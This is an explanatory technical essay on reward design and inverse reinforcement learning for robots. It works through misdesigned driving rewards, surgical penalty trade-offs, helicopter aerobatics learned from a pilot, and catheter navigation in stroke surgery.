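It is hard to tell from a weight alone whether 0.1 is too small a penalty for a cut. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to translate weights into a figure that people can judge. It reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examines the rewards in 10 of them closely.

The method compares three drives. In one the car stays parked, in another it reaches its destination, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. Most people would rank the crash last and the completed trip first. If the reward ranks them the same way, some mixture of completed trips and crashes has exactly the same average return as staying parked. Knox and colleagues find the share of completed trips, $p$, by solving

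$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the return of each drive, without discounting.

One of the papers trained a car to cross an intersection. The car lost 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and it gained 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Staying still until the 20-second limit costs 1. Solving the equation gives

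$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835$$

or about five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is about 20 meters long, so the break-even point is one crash every 0.11 km. A car that crashes any less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

This calculation was possible for nine of the 10 rewards. In seven of those nine, the drive that ended in a crash had a higher return than staying parked, so a policy that maximized the reward would choose to drive even if every drive ended in a crash. One of the seven gave 1 for every meter of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that, under this reward, driving half a kilometer and then wrecking the car had a return of 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

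Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving with about one crash per kilometer scored the same as not driving. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashing is harmless. But the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion. The figures also show how much crashing each reward would allow, and the trained cars may have crashed less often.

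Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalties low. A policy that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and if crashes are penalized heavily, it may learn to stay still and never improve. Scheikl and colleagues warn of the same problem with surgical penalties. Like Knox and colleagues, they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it during training. Knox and colleagues add that the final penalty should reflect the risk people would accept in the real world, rather than the value that made learning easy.

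### A puncture that costs two points

The same test applies to surgery. Suppose a designer gives a suturing robot a reward of 10 for a successful stitch and subtracts 2 if it punctures a nearby vessel. The robot can learn either of two methods.

| Method | Success rate | Puncture rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 0% | 0.70 × 10 = 7 |
| Fast | 95% | 100% | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 |

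Training favors the fast method, which injures every patient, because that method raises the success rate by 25 percentage points. With a reward of 10 for success, the penalty of 2 for a puncture offsets only 20 of those points.

In Knox and colleagues' version of the test, the equivalent of staying parked is leaving the stitch to the surgeon, which earns the robot 0. A clean success earns 10 and a failure with a puncture earns −2. A robot that succeeded cleanly in one attempt out of six and punctured a vessel in the other five would therefore average 0, the same as if it had left every stitch to the surgeon.

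Any penalty above 2.5 puts the careful method ahead, but that threshold applies only to this pair of methods. If the fast method punctured a vessel once in 10 attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 25 to rule it out, and at one in 100 it would have to exceed 250. Ruling it out at such a low puncture rate might also be a mistake. The careful method fails in 30% of attempts, and a failed stitch can mean more time under anesthesia and another pass of the needle through the same tissue, neither of which the designer's reward penalizes.

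### Who could set the price

Engineers currently set the penalty for harm, usually by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues designed their rewards this way. Trial and error doesn't show engineers how bad a puncture is for the patient.

Surgeons know much more about that, and they would probably want different penalties for injuring a small vein and a major artery. Patients have the strongest claim, because they live with both the injury and the failed repair. Few of them could say how many points to deduct for a puncture, but they could more easily say what risk of puncture they would accept to raise the chance of success from 70% to 95%. The indifference test converts their answer into a penalty. An answer of 5% implies a penalty of 50, and 1% implies 250.

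Two patients may well give different answers, and then no single reward suits both. Knox and colleagues expect the same problem in driving, where passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things and the weight given to each group varies from place to place. They also found no established method for measuring how well a reward serves the people it affects.

One suggestion is to express everything in money. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death was worth $116. An engineer could take that figure from a public document instead of inventing one. A surgical robot would also need figures for injuries that people survive, such as a punctured bowel, and those depend more on the patient's age and health.

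### Prices or hard limits

Some people would object to any finite penalty for harm, because a large enough improvement in the success rate can outweigh an injury, and a robot arguably shouldn't be allowed to make that trade. The designer could instead set a hard limit, rejecting every method that punctures a vessel in more than 1% of attempts and choosing the most successful of the rest. This would rule out the fast method, however large the reward for a successful stitch.

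*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) compares two ways to train a system in which a surgeon and a robot steer the same instrument. One includes safety penalties in the reward. The other, called the epigraph route, uses a reward that covers only the task, so progress toward the goal can't offset a safety penalty in the same sum.

Someone still has to choose a limit on puncture risk. No method has zero risk, so a limit of zero would stop the robot from operating. The limit also has to specify which tissue it protects, since every stitch punctures tissue.

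Scheikl and colleagues found that learning was more likely to fail when they enforced a limit by ending the attempt at the first violation. They suspect that the policy can gain by breaking the rule early. If every step carries a penalty of 0.1 and 400 steps remain, continuing without success adds a penalty of 40, while a violation that ends the attempt might add only 10. In all but one of LapGym's tasks, only success ends an attempt early.

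A limit gives the robot no incentive to be gentle below the threshold. The controller that pulls tissue aside receives no penalty for force until it reaches the safe maximum, so the penalty is the same for a light pull as for one just under the limit. A designer can combine a limit with a penalty, for instance by capping the puncture rate at 1% and also subtracting a small amount of reward for every newton of force on the tissue.

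## A helicopter that learned aerobatics from expert pilots

An expert pilot balances accuracy against smoothness many times a minute without giving either a numerical weight. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for estimating such weights from recordings of an expert at work. In papers published between 2006 and 2010, researchers at Stanford University used the idea to teach model helicopters stunts that only exceptional human pilots can fly. The helicopters flew as well as their pilot, and often better, although the researchers still chose the weights in the reward by hand.

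### Which rewards explain the behavior

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the question and asked under which reward functions an observed policy would be the best one. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert always acts optimally. If $a_1$ stands for whatever action the expert takes in each state, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

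$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of every state, $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the expert's expected return from there. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh at Seoul National University, derives it in a few lines. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only the states that follow can make one action better than another.

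A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. Every state then has a value of zero, so no action is worse than any other, even one that crashes the helicopter. Many less trivial rewards also meet it. For example, adding a potential-based bonus like those in the block-stacking case leaves the best policy unchanged, so nobody can tell from an expert's optimal behavior whether the expert's reward includes one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't determine the reward.

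Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Their method picks the reward function under which departing from the expert's actions would lose the most reward, while capping the size of the rewards and favoring functions that are zero in most states. This excludes the all-zero function, under which departures lose nothing. But the rule is only a rule of thumb, and an expert's real objective may not fit it.

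### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn a task without being given the true reward. Their example was highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane choice and much else. They wrote that they could both drive, but neither could confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

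They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one or whether it is in the right lane. The designer supplies the features, and the weights $w$ are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of the features that it produces on average:

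$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The expected return of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, and the algorithm looks for a policy that matches them:

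1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use these weights as the reward and train a new policy by reinforcement learning.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

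The length of $w$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Without that limit, doubling all the weights would double the margin, and step 2 would have no answer.

The weights in step 2 mainly distinguish the expert from the policies found so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares them to a classifier, with each new policy trained to pass as the expert. Toussaint's *Inverse RL* (2024) notes a very similar idea in adversarial imitation, a later family of methods that use a neural network as the classifier.

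When the loop stops, the designer can inspect the policies it has produced and pick one, or a program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The random mixture matches the expert only on average, so it could combine a policy that is too cautious with one that is too bold.

The guarantee takes one line. If $\tilde{\pi}$ is the final policy or mixture, then

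$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - w \cdot \mu_E \right| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \,\lVert \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; 1 \cdot \varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors to at most the product of their lengths. Suppose the policy's expectations for two features differ from the expert's by 0.03 and −0.04, a gap of length 0.05. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the returns differ by 0.03. With the worst possible weights, 0.6 and −0.8, they differ by 0.05. The designer can therefore guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 without knowing the true weights.

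The guarantee covers only the listed features. If the expert also cares about something those features miss, the possible loss grows with the size of the missing part. The policy is also guaranteed to do only about as well as the expert, so a poor demonstrator leads to a poor policy.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough, in the worst case, to estimate $\mu_E$. With 24 features, their formula gives about 33,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. In their test on a simulated 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the policy close to the expert's performance. Methods that directly copied the expert's actions needed far more.

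They then tried the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds of the loop, they chose one policy per style by inspection. The collision figures below are roughly the share of time the car was in contact with another car.

| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
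|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 |

The algorithm copied the reckless styles about as faithfully as the careful ones. In the last style, the driver was indifferent to other cars, but the learned reward had a small positive weight for hitting them. The policy behaved much as the driver did, even though this weight misrepresented what the driver wanted.

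### The first flips and funnels

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) worked with a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 meters long and weighing 6 kg. Random exploration, which is harmless in a driving simulator, would certainly have crashed it, so a human pilot flew it instead, moving each control through its range. The researchers used five minutes of this data to build a model of the dynamics good enough for flips and rolls. They then searched for a policy in simulation and tested it on the helicopter. If the test went badly, they added the new flight data to the model and repeated the process, which never took more than three rounds.

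The reward had 24 terms:

$$R = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} w_i\,x_i^2$$

Each $x_i$ measures something the policy should keep small, such as the error in position or heading, the size of a control input, its change since the previous step, or an accumulated error. The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and planned to use Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to find the 24 weights.

The algorithm's intermediate reward weights often led to policies that were unsafe to fly. Its guarantee covers the policies it ends with, not the ones it tries before then. A reward that neglects altitude for one round is harmless in a simulator but can destroy a real helicopter.

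The researchers compared the autonomous flights with the pilot's and adjusted by hand the weights of the features that differed most. They described this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights until the simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it hadn't done in the pilot's flips, so the researchers raised the penalty for changing the controls, and the oscillation stopped. They used the same weights for the roll.

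The helicopter's best results came in the funnel, a fast circle flown sideways with the body tilted steeply. It flew 12 circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 meters and a heading error of 15 degrees. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most. The flips and rolls were reliable, but the team later rated them novice level.

### Recovering the maneuver the pilot intended

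The 2006 reward penalized deviation from a target trajectory, which the researchers had to write by hand. This worked to some extent for flips and rolls. It failed completely for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The tilt, thrust and movement depend on one another in such a complicated way that the helicopter could not fly any of the tic-toc trajectories the researchers wrote.

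Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the target maneuver from demonstrations. Their pilot, Garett Oku, could fly stunts with a helicopter he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. Oku flew each maneuver about ten times, and the researchers typically kept the best five or so. Each of these was flawed in a different way, so together they held more information about the intended maneuver than any single one.

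Simply averaging the recordings doesn't work. The pilot flies some parts faster in one attempt than in another, so at the same point in time the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and only starting to turn in the next. The average of several real flights can also be a path that no helicopter can follow.

The 2010 method treats each recording as a noisy copy of one hidden, intended trajectory, stretched or compressed in time. It starts with a rough alignment of the recordings and estimates the intended trajectory that best fits them all while staying roughly consistent with the helicopter's dynamics. It then realigns each recording to that trajectory using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, and repeats the two steps until the results converge.

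A separate term accounts for the slow drift that even an expert can't avoid. The researchers also added a few facts that a flying instructor might tell a student, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the ones Oku flew.

Aligning the recordings also improved the dynamics model. The general model, which the team fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, left out the movement of the air stirred up by the helicopter, and in violent maneuvers its predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. Once the recordings were aligned, the same errors appeared at the same points in the maneuver, so the team could fit a correction for each moment.

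### What the helicopters flew

With these methods the helicopters flew loops, flips, rolls, tic-tocs and two airshows of stunts flown without a pause. The tic-toc, which had failed with hand-written targets, worked on the first attempt. During rolls, the spread in the helicopter's position was about 2.3 meters, half that of the earlier method. The typical position error in one airshow fell from 3.29 meters on the first run to 1.75 meters after the researchers added data from the autonomous flights to the model. Teaching a new maneuver took less than an hour.

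The autonomous flights usually followed the target more consistently than Oku had, and he agreed that they were better than his demonstrations. The tracking comparison slightly favors the machine, because its reward measured closeness to the target. But Oku was judging the flying as an expert, so his opinion is stronger evidence than the position error alone.

In a maneuver called chaos, the helicopter flips in place while spinning around its own axis at more than 300 degrees a second. Oku didn't demonstrate this maneuver, so the researchers took the target from his ordinary flips, separated the spin from the rest of the motion, and set the spin rate themselves. A policy that only copied Oku's control movements could not have flown chaos, because the right movements change constantly as the helicopter spins.

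They also taught a helicopter to land with its engine off. The pilot has to use the descent to keep the rotor turning, then use the rotor's stored energy to slow the helicopter just above the ground. The helicopter did this 25 times without damage. That is a strong result for such a maneuver, though a helicopter with a true failure rate of 11% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making 25 clean landings in a row.

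### How much of the reward came from the pilot

| Part of the objective | Flips, rolls and funnels (2006) | Airshows (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Target trajectory | Written by hand | Inferred from about five demonstrations, with some hints added by hand |
| Terms in the reward | Chosen by hand | Chosen by hand |
| Weights of the terms | Set by hand after comparison with a pilot's flight | Chosen by the researchers, and a wide range worked |

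In 2006, the algorithm set none of the 24 final weights, and demonstrations influenced them only through the researchers' judgment. In 2010, demonstrations supplied the target trajectory, the most important part of the reward, but not the penalty for deviating from it. Abbeel and colleagues make this distinction when they describe inverse reinforcement learning as related work that extracts a reward function rather than a trajectory.

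The researchers set even more by hand for the engine-off landing. They chose typical speeds from Oku's glides as targets, then stretched his best demonstration of the final slowdown in time so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed.

The 2010 paper suggests that the weights had stopped mattering much because the inferred target was very close to something the helicopter could fly, so the policy could keep all the errors small at once. If a target is impossible to follow, the policy has to trade some accuracy in position for accuracy in heading, and the weights determine how much. In surgery, however, when a quicker stitch carries a higher risk of puncture, even a perfectly feasible plan requires a choice about how much risk to accept.

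### Maximum entropy: allowing for imperfect experts

Ng and Russell's condition assumes an expert who never makes a mistake, and even Oku's best flights had flaws. Matching feature expectations has a different gap, because many policies can match the same averages and the algorithm has no principled way to choose between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems with a probability for every trajectory. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

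$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \mu(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\,w \cdot \mu(\xi')}}$$

where $\mu(\xi)$ contains the feature totals along that trajectory, so $w \cdot \mu(\xi)$ is its return. Good trajectories are the most likely, slightly worse ones a little less so, and terrible ones very rare. Two trajectories with the same return are equally likely. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond the match itself.

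To find the weights, a program makes the demonstrations as probable as it can. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w \cdot \hat{\mu}$ minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the demonstrated features. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_w L = \hat{\mu} - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi)\,\mu(\xi)$$

or the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict. If the expert shows more of a feature than predicted, its weight goes up.

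Suppose a taxi driver can take a main road in 12 minutes or a back road in 10, and takes the back road on 8 trips out of 10. The trips average 10.4 minutes. The only feature is time, and its weight starts at zero.

| Weight per minute | Predicted share on the back road | Predicted average time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0 | −0.6 |
| −0.3 | 65% | 10.7 | −0.3 |
| −0.693 | 80% | 10.4 | 0 |

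The first step moves the weight by half the gradient, to −0.3, and further steps bring it to −0.693, where the prediction matches the demonstration. The two trips on the slower road let the program estimate how strongly the driver cares about time. If the driver had taken the back road every time, the weight would have kept falling without limit.

If we add a second feature, the number of turns (2 on the main road and 6 on the back road), and start again from zero, the program settles on about −0.14 per minute and +0.28 per turn. These weights also predict 80% exactly, but they describe a driver who enjoys turning. Given two 10-minute routes with 2 and 6 turns, a driver with this reward would choose the one with 6 three times out of four. A driver who is only in a hurry wouldn't care, and one who dislikes turns would choose the one with 2. The program can distinguish hurry from a liking for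 turns only if it also sees choices in which time and turns differ in another proportion, such as the choice between the two 10-minute routes.

Ziebart and colleagues learned the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from a varied dataset of more than 100,000 miles of GPS records, using features such as road type and number of lanes. A program can compute the sum over all routes in a road network, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, so for robots the sum usually has to be estimated.

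### Why the helicopter was a favorable case

The Stanford team could predict what the helicopter would do, which is harder with soft tissue. Their crude model was accurate enough to start from, and they used the aligned demonstrations to correct it where it was wrong.

A short list of numbers for position, speed, orientation and rotation also captured most of what matters in a flip, and the helicopter's sensors and cameras on the ground measured all of them. Nobody has such a list for an operation. Oku could also repeat a maneuver ten times under nearly the same conditions, whereas a surgeon operates on each patient once and finds different anatomy in the next.

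It was easy to see whether a maneuver had succeeded, and the consequences of failure were limited. A human pilot stood by throughout, and the computer had control only while that pilot held down a switch on the transmitter. A crash would have destroyed a hobby helicopter and its sensors.

The helicopters also flew in an empty sky, where an ideal loop looks the same on every flight. That is why a reward for staying close to a demonstrated trajectory worked for them in 2010. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had argued that such a reward is useless for highway driving, because the traffic is different every time. Surgery is closer to highway driving, since a path that was right for one patient may cut in the wrong place in the next.

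### Inverse reinforcement learning on robots in 2025 and 2026

Robotics has since moved toward larger models that need no explicit reward to begin learning. In their October 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift to end-to-end systems, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models learn mostly by imitation, as did the policy that removed rabbits' appendixes.

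When newer systems do need a reward, it often comes from language models or vision-language models, as in the block-stacking case. These models draw on general knowledge about tasks, so they can start without recordings of an expert performing the task. They don't show how a particular expert balances speed against risk, which inverse reinforcement learning was meant to infer.

Toussaint gives two reasons for inferring the reward behind a demonstration. A robot can apply the reward where the right actions are different, and it may outperform its teacher. The helicopters did a little of each, in the chaos maneuver and in the airshows, with a learned target and hand-set weights. In medicine, a reward with a few named terms has a further advantage because a surgeon can read it and object to a weight that looks wrong. This is much harder with the millions of parameters in an imitation policy,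 which is one reason to try inferring rewards from surgeons as well as pilots.

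## Guiding a catheter with a reward inferred from experts

Researchers at King's College London have tried inverse reinforcement learning on mechanical thrombectomy, a stroke operation in which instruments travel through the arteries toward the brain. *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Karstensen and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward inferred from demonstrations with a hand-written reward and with a combination of the two. In simulation, the policy trained on the inferred reward alone succeeded in about half of attempts, and the combination did slightly better than the hand-written reward.

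### Removing a clot through an artery

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. Mechanical thrombectomy removes the clot from inside the artery. The operator usually inserts a guidewire and a catheter (a hollow tube) at the groin and pushes them up the aorta and into a carotid artery in the neck. The operator then advances a finer wire and catheter to the clot and pulls the clot out with a small mesh or sucks it out. The operator moves the instruments by pushing, pulling and twisting their outer ends while watching the tips on X-ray images.

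Patients do better the sooner the clot is removed, but few hospitals have specialists who can remove it. In the United States, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible patients get the treatment each year, according to the *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* program page of the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H).

The 2024 study covers the first part of the route, from the pelvis to the internal carotid artery. Robertshaw and colleagues used two CT scans to build a model of the arteries with rigid walls and no blood. About 7.5 times a second, the policy set how fast each instrument moved and turned. It received the target's coordinates, its own previous action and the positions of three points near the tip of each instrument, all in two dimensions, but no picture of the vessels. An attempt succeeded if the tip came within 5 mm of the target before the time limit of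 400 steps, or about 53 seconds.

The demonstrations were 20 runs steered with a keyboard in this simulator, ten to each internal carotid artery. Robertshaw and colleagues acknowledge that accurate recordings of an experienced specialist's actions could produce a better reward.

### Inferring the reward

They used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi routes, and trained one reward network for each carotid artery. The formula in the catheter study gives a probability to each action rather than to a whole route:

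$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{R_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R_i(s,a')}}$$

Here $R_i(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ when the target is in artery $i$. Training adjusts the rewards to make the demonstrator's actions likely.

This formula's weakness is that it compares only actions in the same state. Rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions give them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do rewards of 101 and 100, so the demonstrations can't determine how much better one state is than another. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole attempt, so a policy could collect far more by staying in the state with the larger rewards.

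The hand-written dense reward was

$$R_1 = -0.005 - 0.001\,\Delta\ell + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tip reaches the target} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the remaining distance, measured along the center of the arteries. The first term penalizes delay. The second is almost exactly a potential-based bonus like those in the block-stacking case, with a potential of $-0.001\,\ell$, so it guides learning with almost no effect on which policy is best.

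The combined reward was $R_3 = R_1 + 0.001\,R_2$, where $R_2$ is the inferred reward. Robertshaw and colleagues call this reward shaping, but their method does not constrain $R_2$ to be potential-based, so adding it can change which policy is best.

### Half the attempts succeeded

| Reward | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from demonstrations | 48% | 59.2 s |
| Hand-written dense reward | 96% | 24.9 s |
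| Combination | 100% | 22.6 s |

The time given for the inferred reward can't be right as defined, because it is supposed to be an average over successful attempts but is longer than the 53-second limit.

Robertshaw and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the instruments entering the wrong artery. In their example, the target was in the right carotid artery, but the instruments went up the left vertebral artery. Near the skull, the vertebral artery and the internal carotid on the same side are only about 10 mm apart, but the route between them runs back down to the aorta. The researchers suspect that the inferred reward ignored the vessel walls and was high wherever the straight-line distance from the tip to the target was short. The hand-written reward avoids this mistake because it measures distance along the arteries.

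The combination's advantage over the hand-written reward is small, at four fewer failures in 100 attempts. Robertshaw and colleagues report a p-value of 0.045, but a Fisher exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a real difference. They also evaluated each policy about 40 times during training and reported its best result, which makes small differences less reliable.

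In this experiment, the demonstrations may have improved an objective that engineers had already written, but they couldn't replace it. The engineers supplied the map of the arteries, the bonus for arriving, the penalty for delay and the weight given to the inferred reward. In the helicopter airshows, by contrast, demonstrations supplied the target trajectory.

The policy also learned one expert habit without the demonstrations. When the program tracked both the guidewire and the stiffer catheter, the policy took the catheter up to the aortic arch to steady the wire, as specialists do, but it left the catheter near the pelvis when the program tracked only the guidewire. Both versions used the hand-written reward, so the difference came from what the policy could observe.

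### New patients and a penalty for force

*Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* (Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) covers the second part of the route, where the finer instruments travel from the carotid artery to an artery inside the brain. A robotics engineer with two years of tuition from a specialist gave 40 demonstrations, which were recorded in models of ten patients' arteries.

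Policies trained with the inferred reward alone succeeded in 44% of attempts even when training and testing used the same patient's arteries, so the researchers did not test that reward alone in the harder setting, where policies trained on ten patients' arteries and then navigated those of two other patients.

| Reward | Success rate | Average time | Average force at the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93% | 8.1 s | 0.29 N |
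| Combination | 88% | 13.6 s | 0.27 N |
| Hand-written, with force penalty | 78% | 4.5 s | 0.24 N |
| Combination, with force penalty | 96% | 7.0 s | 0.24 N |

Without the force penalty, adding the inferred reward made the policy slower and slightly less successful. With the penalty, it raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the version with both had the best balance of signals. They had tuned the weights by checking success, time and force after each training run, so the balance was partly the result of trial and error. The best version's lead over the plain hand-written reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.306).

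Demonstrations contributed more directly to the force penalty. The force at the tip never exceeded 0.80 newtons in the recordings, so the researchers penalized anything above 0.85. They chose the size of the penalty themselves, setting it at 0.01 per newton of excess force at each step. At 1.5 newtons, a proposed threshold for rupturing a vessel, the penalty is 0.0065 per step, only slightly more than the 0.005 for a step of delay. A policy could press that hard for about 150 steps before the penalties canceled the reward for reaching the target. In the tests, the force stayed at or below 1.0 newton.

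### From simulation to a physical model

The group's next two systems used only a hand-written reward. In *World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Granados and colleagues, 2025), a single policy learned to navigate five stretches of the first part of the route in ten patients' arteries. The program planned ahead using a learned world model, which predicts how the instruments will respond. Its average success rate was 65%, compared with 37% for the group's earlier algorithm on the same tasks.

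In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) then tested policies on a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, using a motorized device to move a real wire and catheter. They trained a separate policy for each stretch of the route and used a fixed rule to switch between them. The version trained on ten patients reached the right common carotid artery from the groin in all ten trials, and the right internal carotid artery from the aorta in eight of ten.

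In the physical model, the policy failed every trial on the left side, although in simulation it had succeeded in 100% and 76% of attempts on the two left-side tasks in the same patient's arteries. The left carotid branches off at a sharper angle, and the catheter had a straight tip. A specialist with ten years' experience as a consultant succeeded on the left side in only two of ten attempts in the physical model, and said an operator would normally choose a catheter with a curved tip. The researchers suspect that friction and the properties of the instruments differed from the simulation. They didn't measure force on the vessel walls, so a successful trial may still have involved dangerous pressure.

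These trials used a hand-written reward, so they don't test whether an inferred reward would help outside the simulator. In early 2025, Robertshaw and colleagues still thought expert demonstrations could be useful, perhaps through a different form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### SWIRL: one reward for each segment

Earlier work tried to make inferred rewards easier to learn from. In *HIRL* (2016), Krishnan, Garg and colleagues point out that the ultimate concern in suturing is the size of the scar, but a robot learns more easily from shorter-term goals, such as making each stitch uniform. Their method looks for these goals in the demonstrations.

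Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, developed the idea into an algorithm with three phases:

1. It finds points where the motion changes character, for example when an instrument makes contact, and keeps those that appear in every demonstration. These points divide the task into segments.
2. It infers a separate reward for each segment.
3. It trains a policy on the sequence of rewards and records which points the robot has already reached, so the robot can't collect a later reward by skipping a step.

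In its simplest form, the reward for segment $i$ is

$$R_i(s) = -(s - \mu_i)^{\top} C_i\,(s - \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the center of the region where the segment ends, and $C_i$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how much the measurements vary during the segment. A measurement that varies little gets a large weight. Suppose an instrument's height typically varies by 1 mm and its sideways position by 10 mm, independently of each other. An error of 1 mm in height then costs as much as an error of 10 mm sideways.

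This rule treats consistency as a sign of importance. That is often reasonable, since a surgeon who holds a needle at the same angle every time probably has a reason. But a measurement may also be constant because every recording used the same table height, and the reward would then penalize the robot for adapting to a different table.

In a simulated parallel-parking task, Krishnan and colleagues found that a policy trained with rewards for separate segments reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer steps than one trained with ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. When the car couldn't observe its own speed, only the segmented method reached that success rate. A later version of SWIRL also included an experiment in which a da Vinci robot handled deformable material.

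### A discriminator as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, called the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the expert rather than from the policy. In a common version, the policy's reward is

$$r(s,a) = -\log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr)$$

An action receives a reward of 0.11 if the discriminator assigns a 10% probability that it is the expert's, and 2.30 if the probability is 90%. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's behavior more like the expert's, the discriminator then trains on the new behavior, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write a reward term for smoothness or grip if the discriminator can use the recorded data to detect how the policy differs from the expert in those respects.

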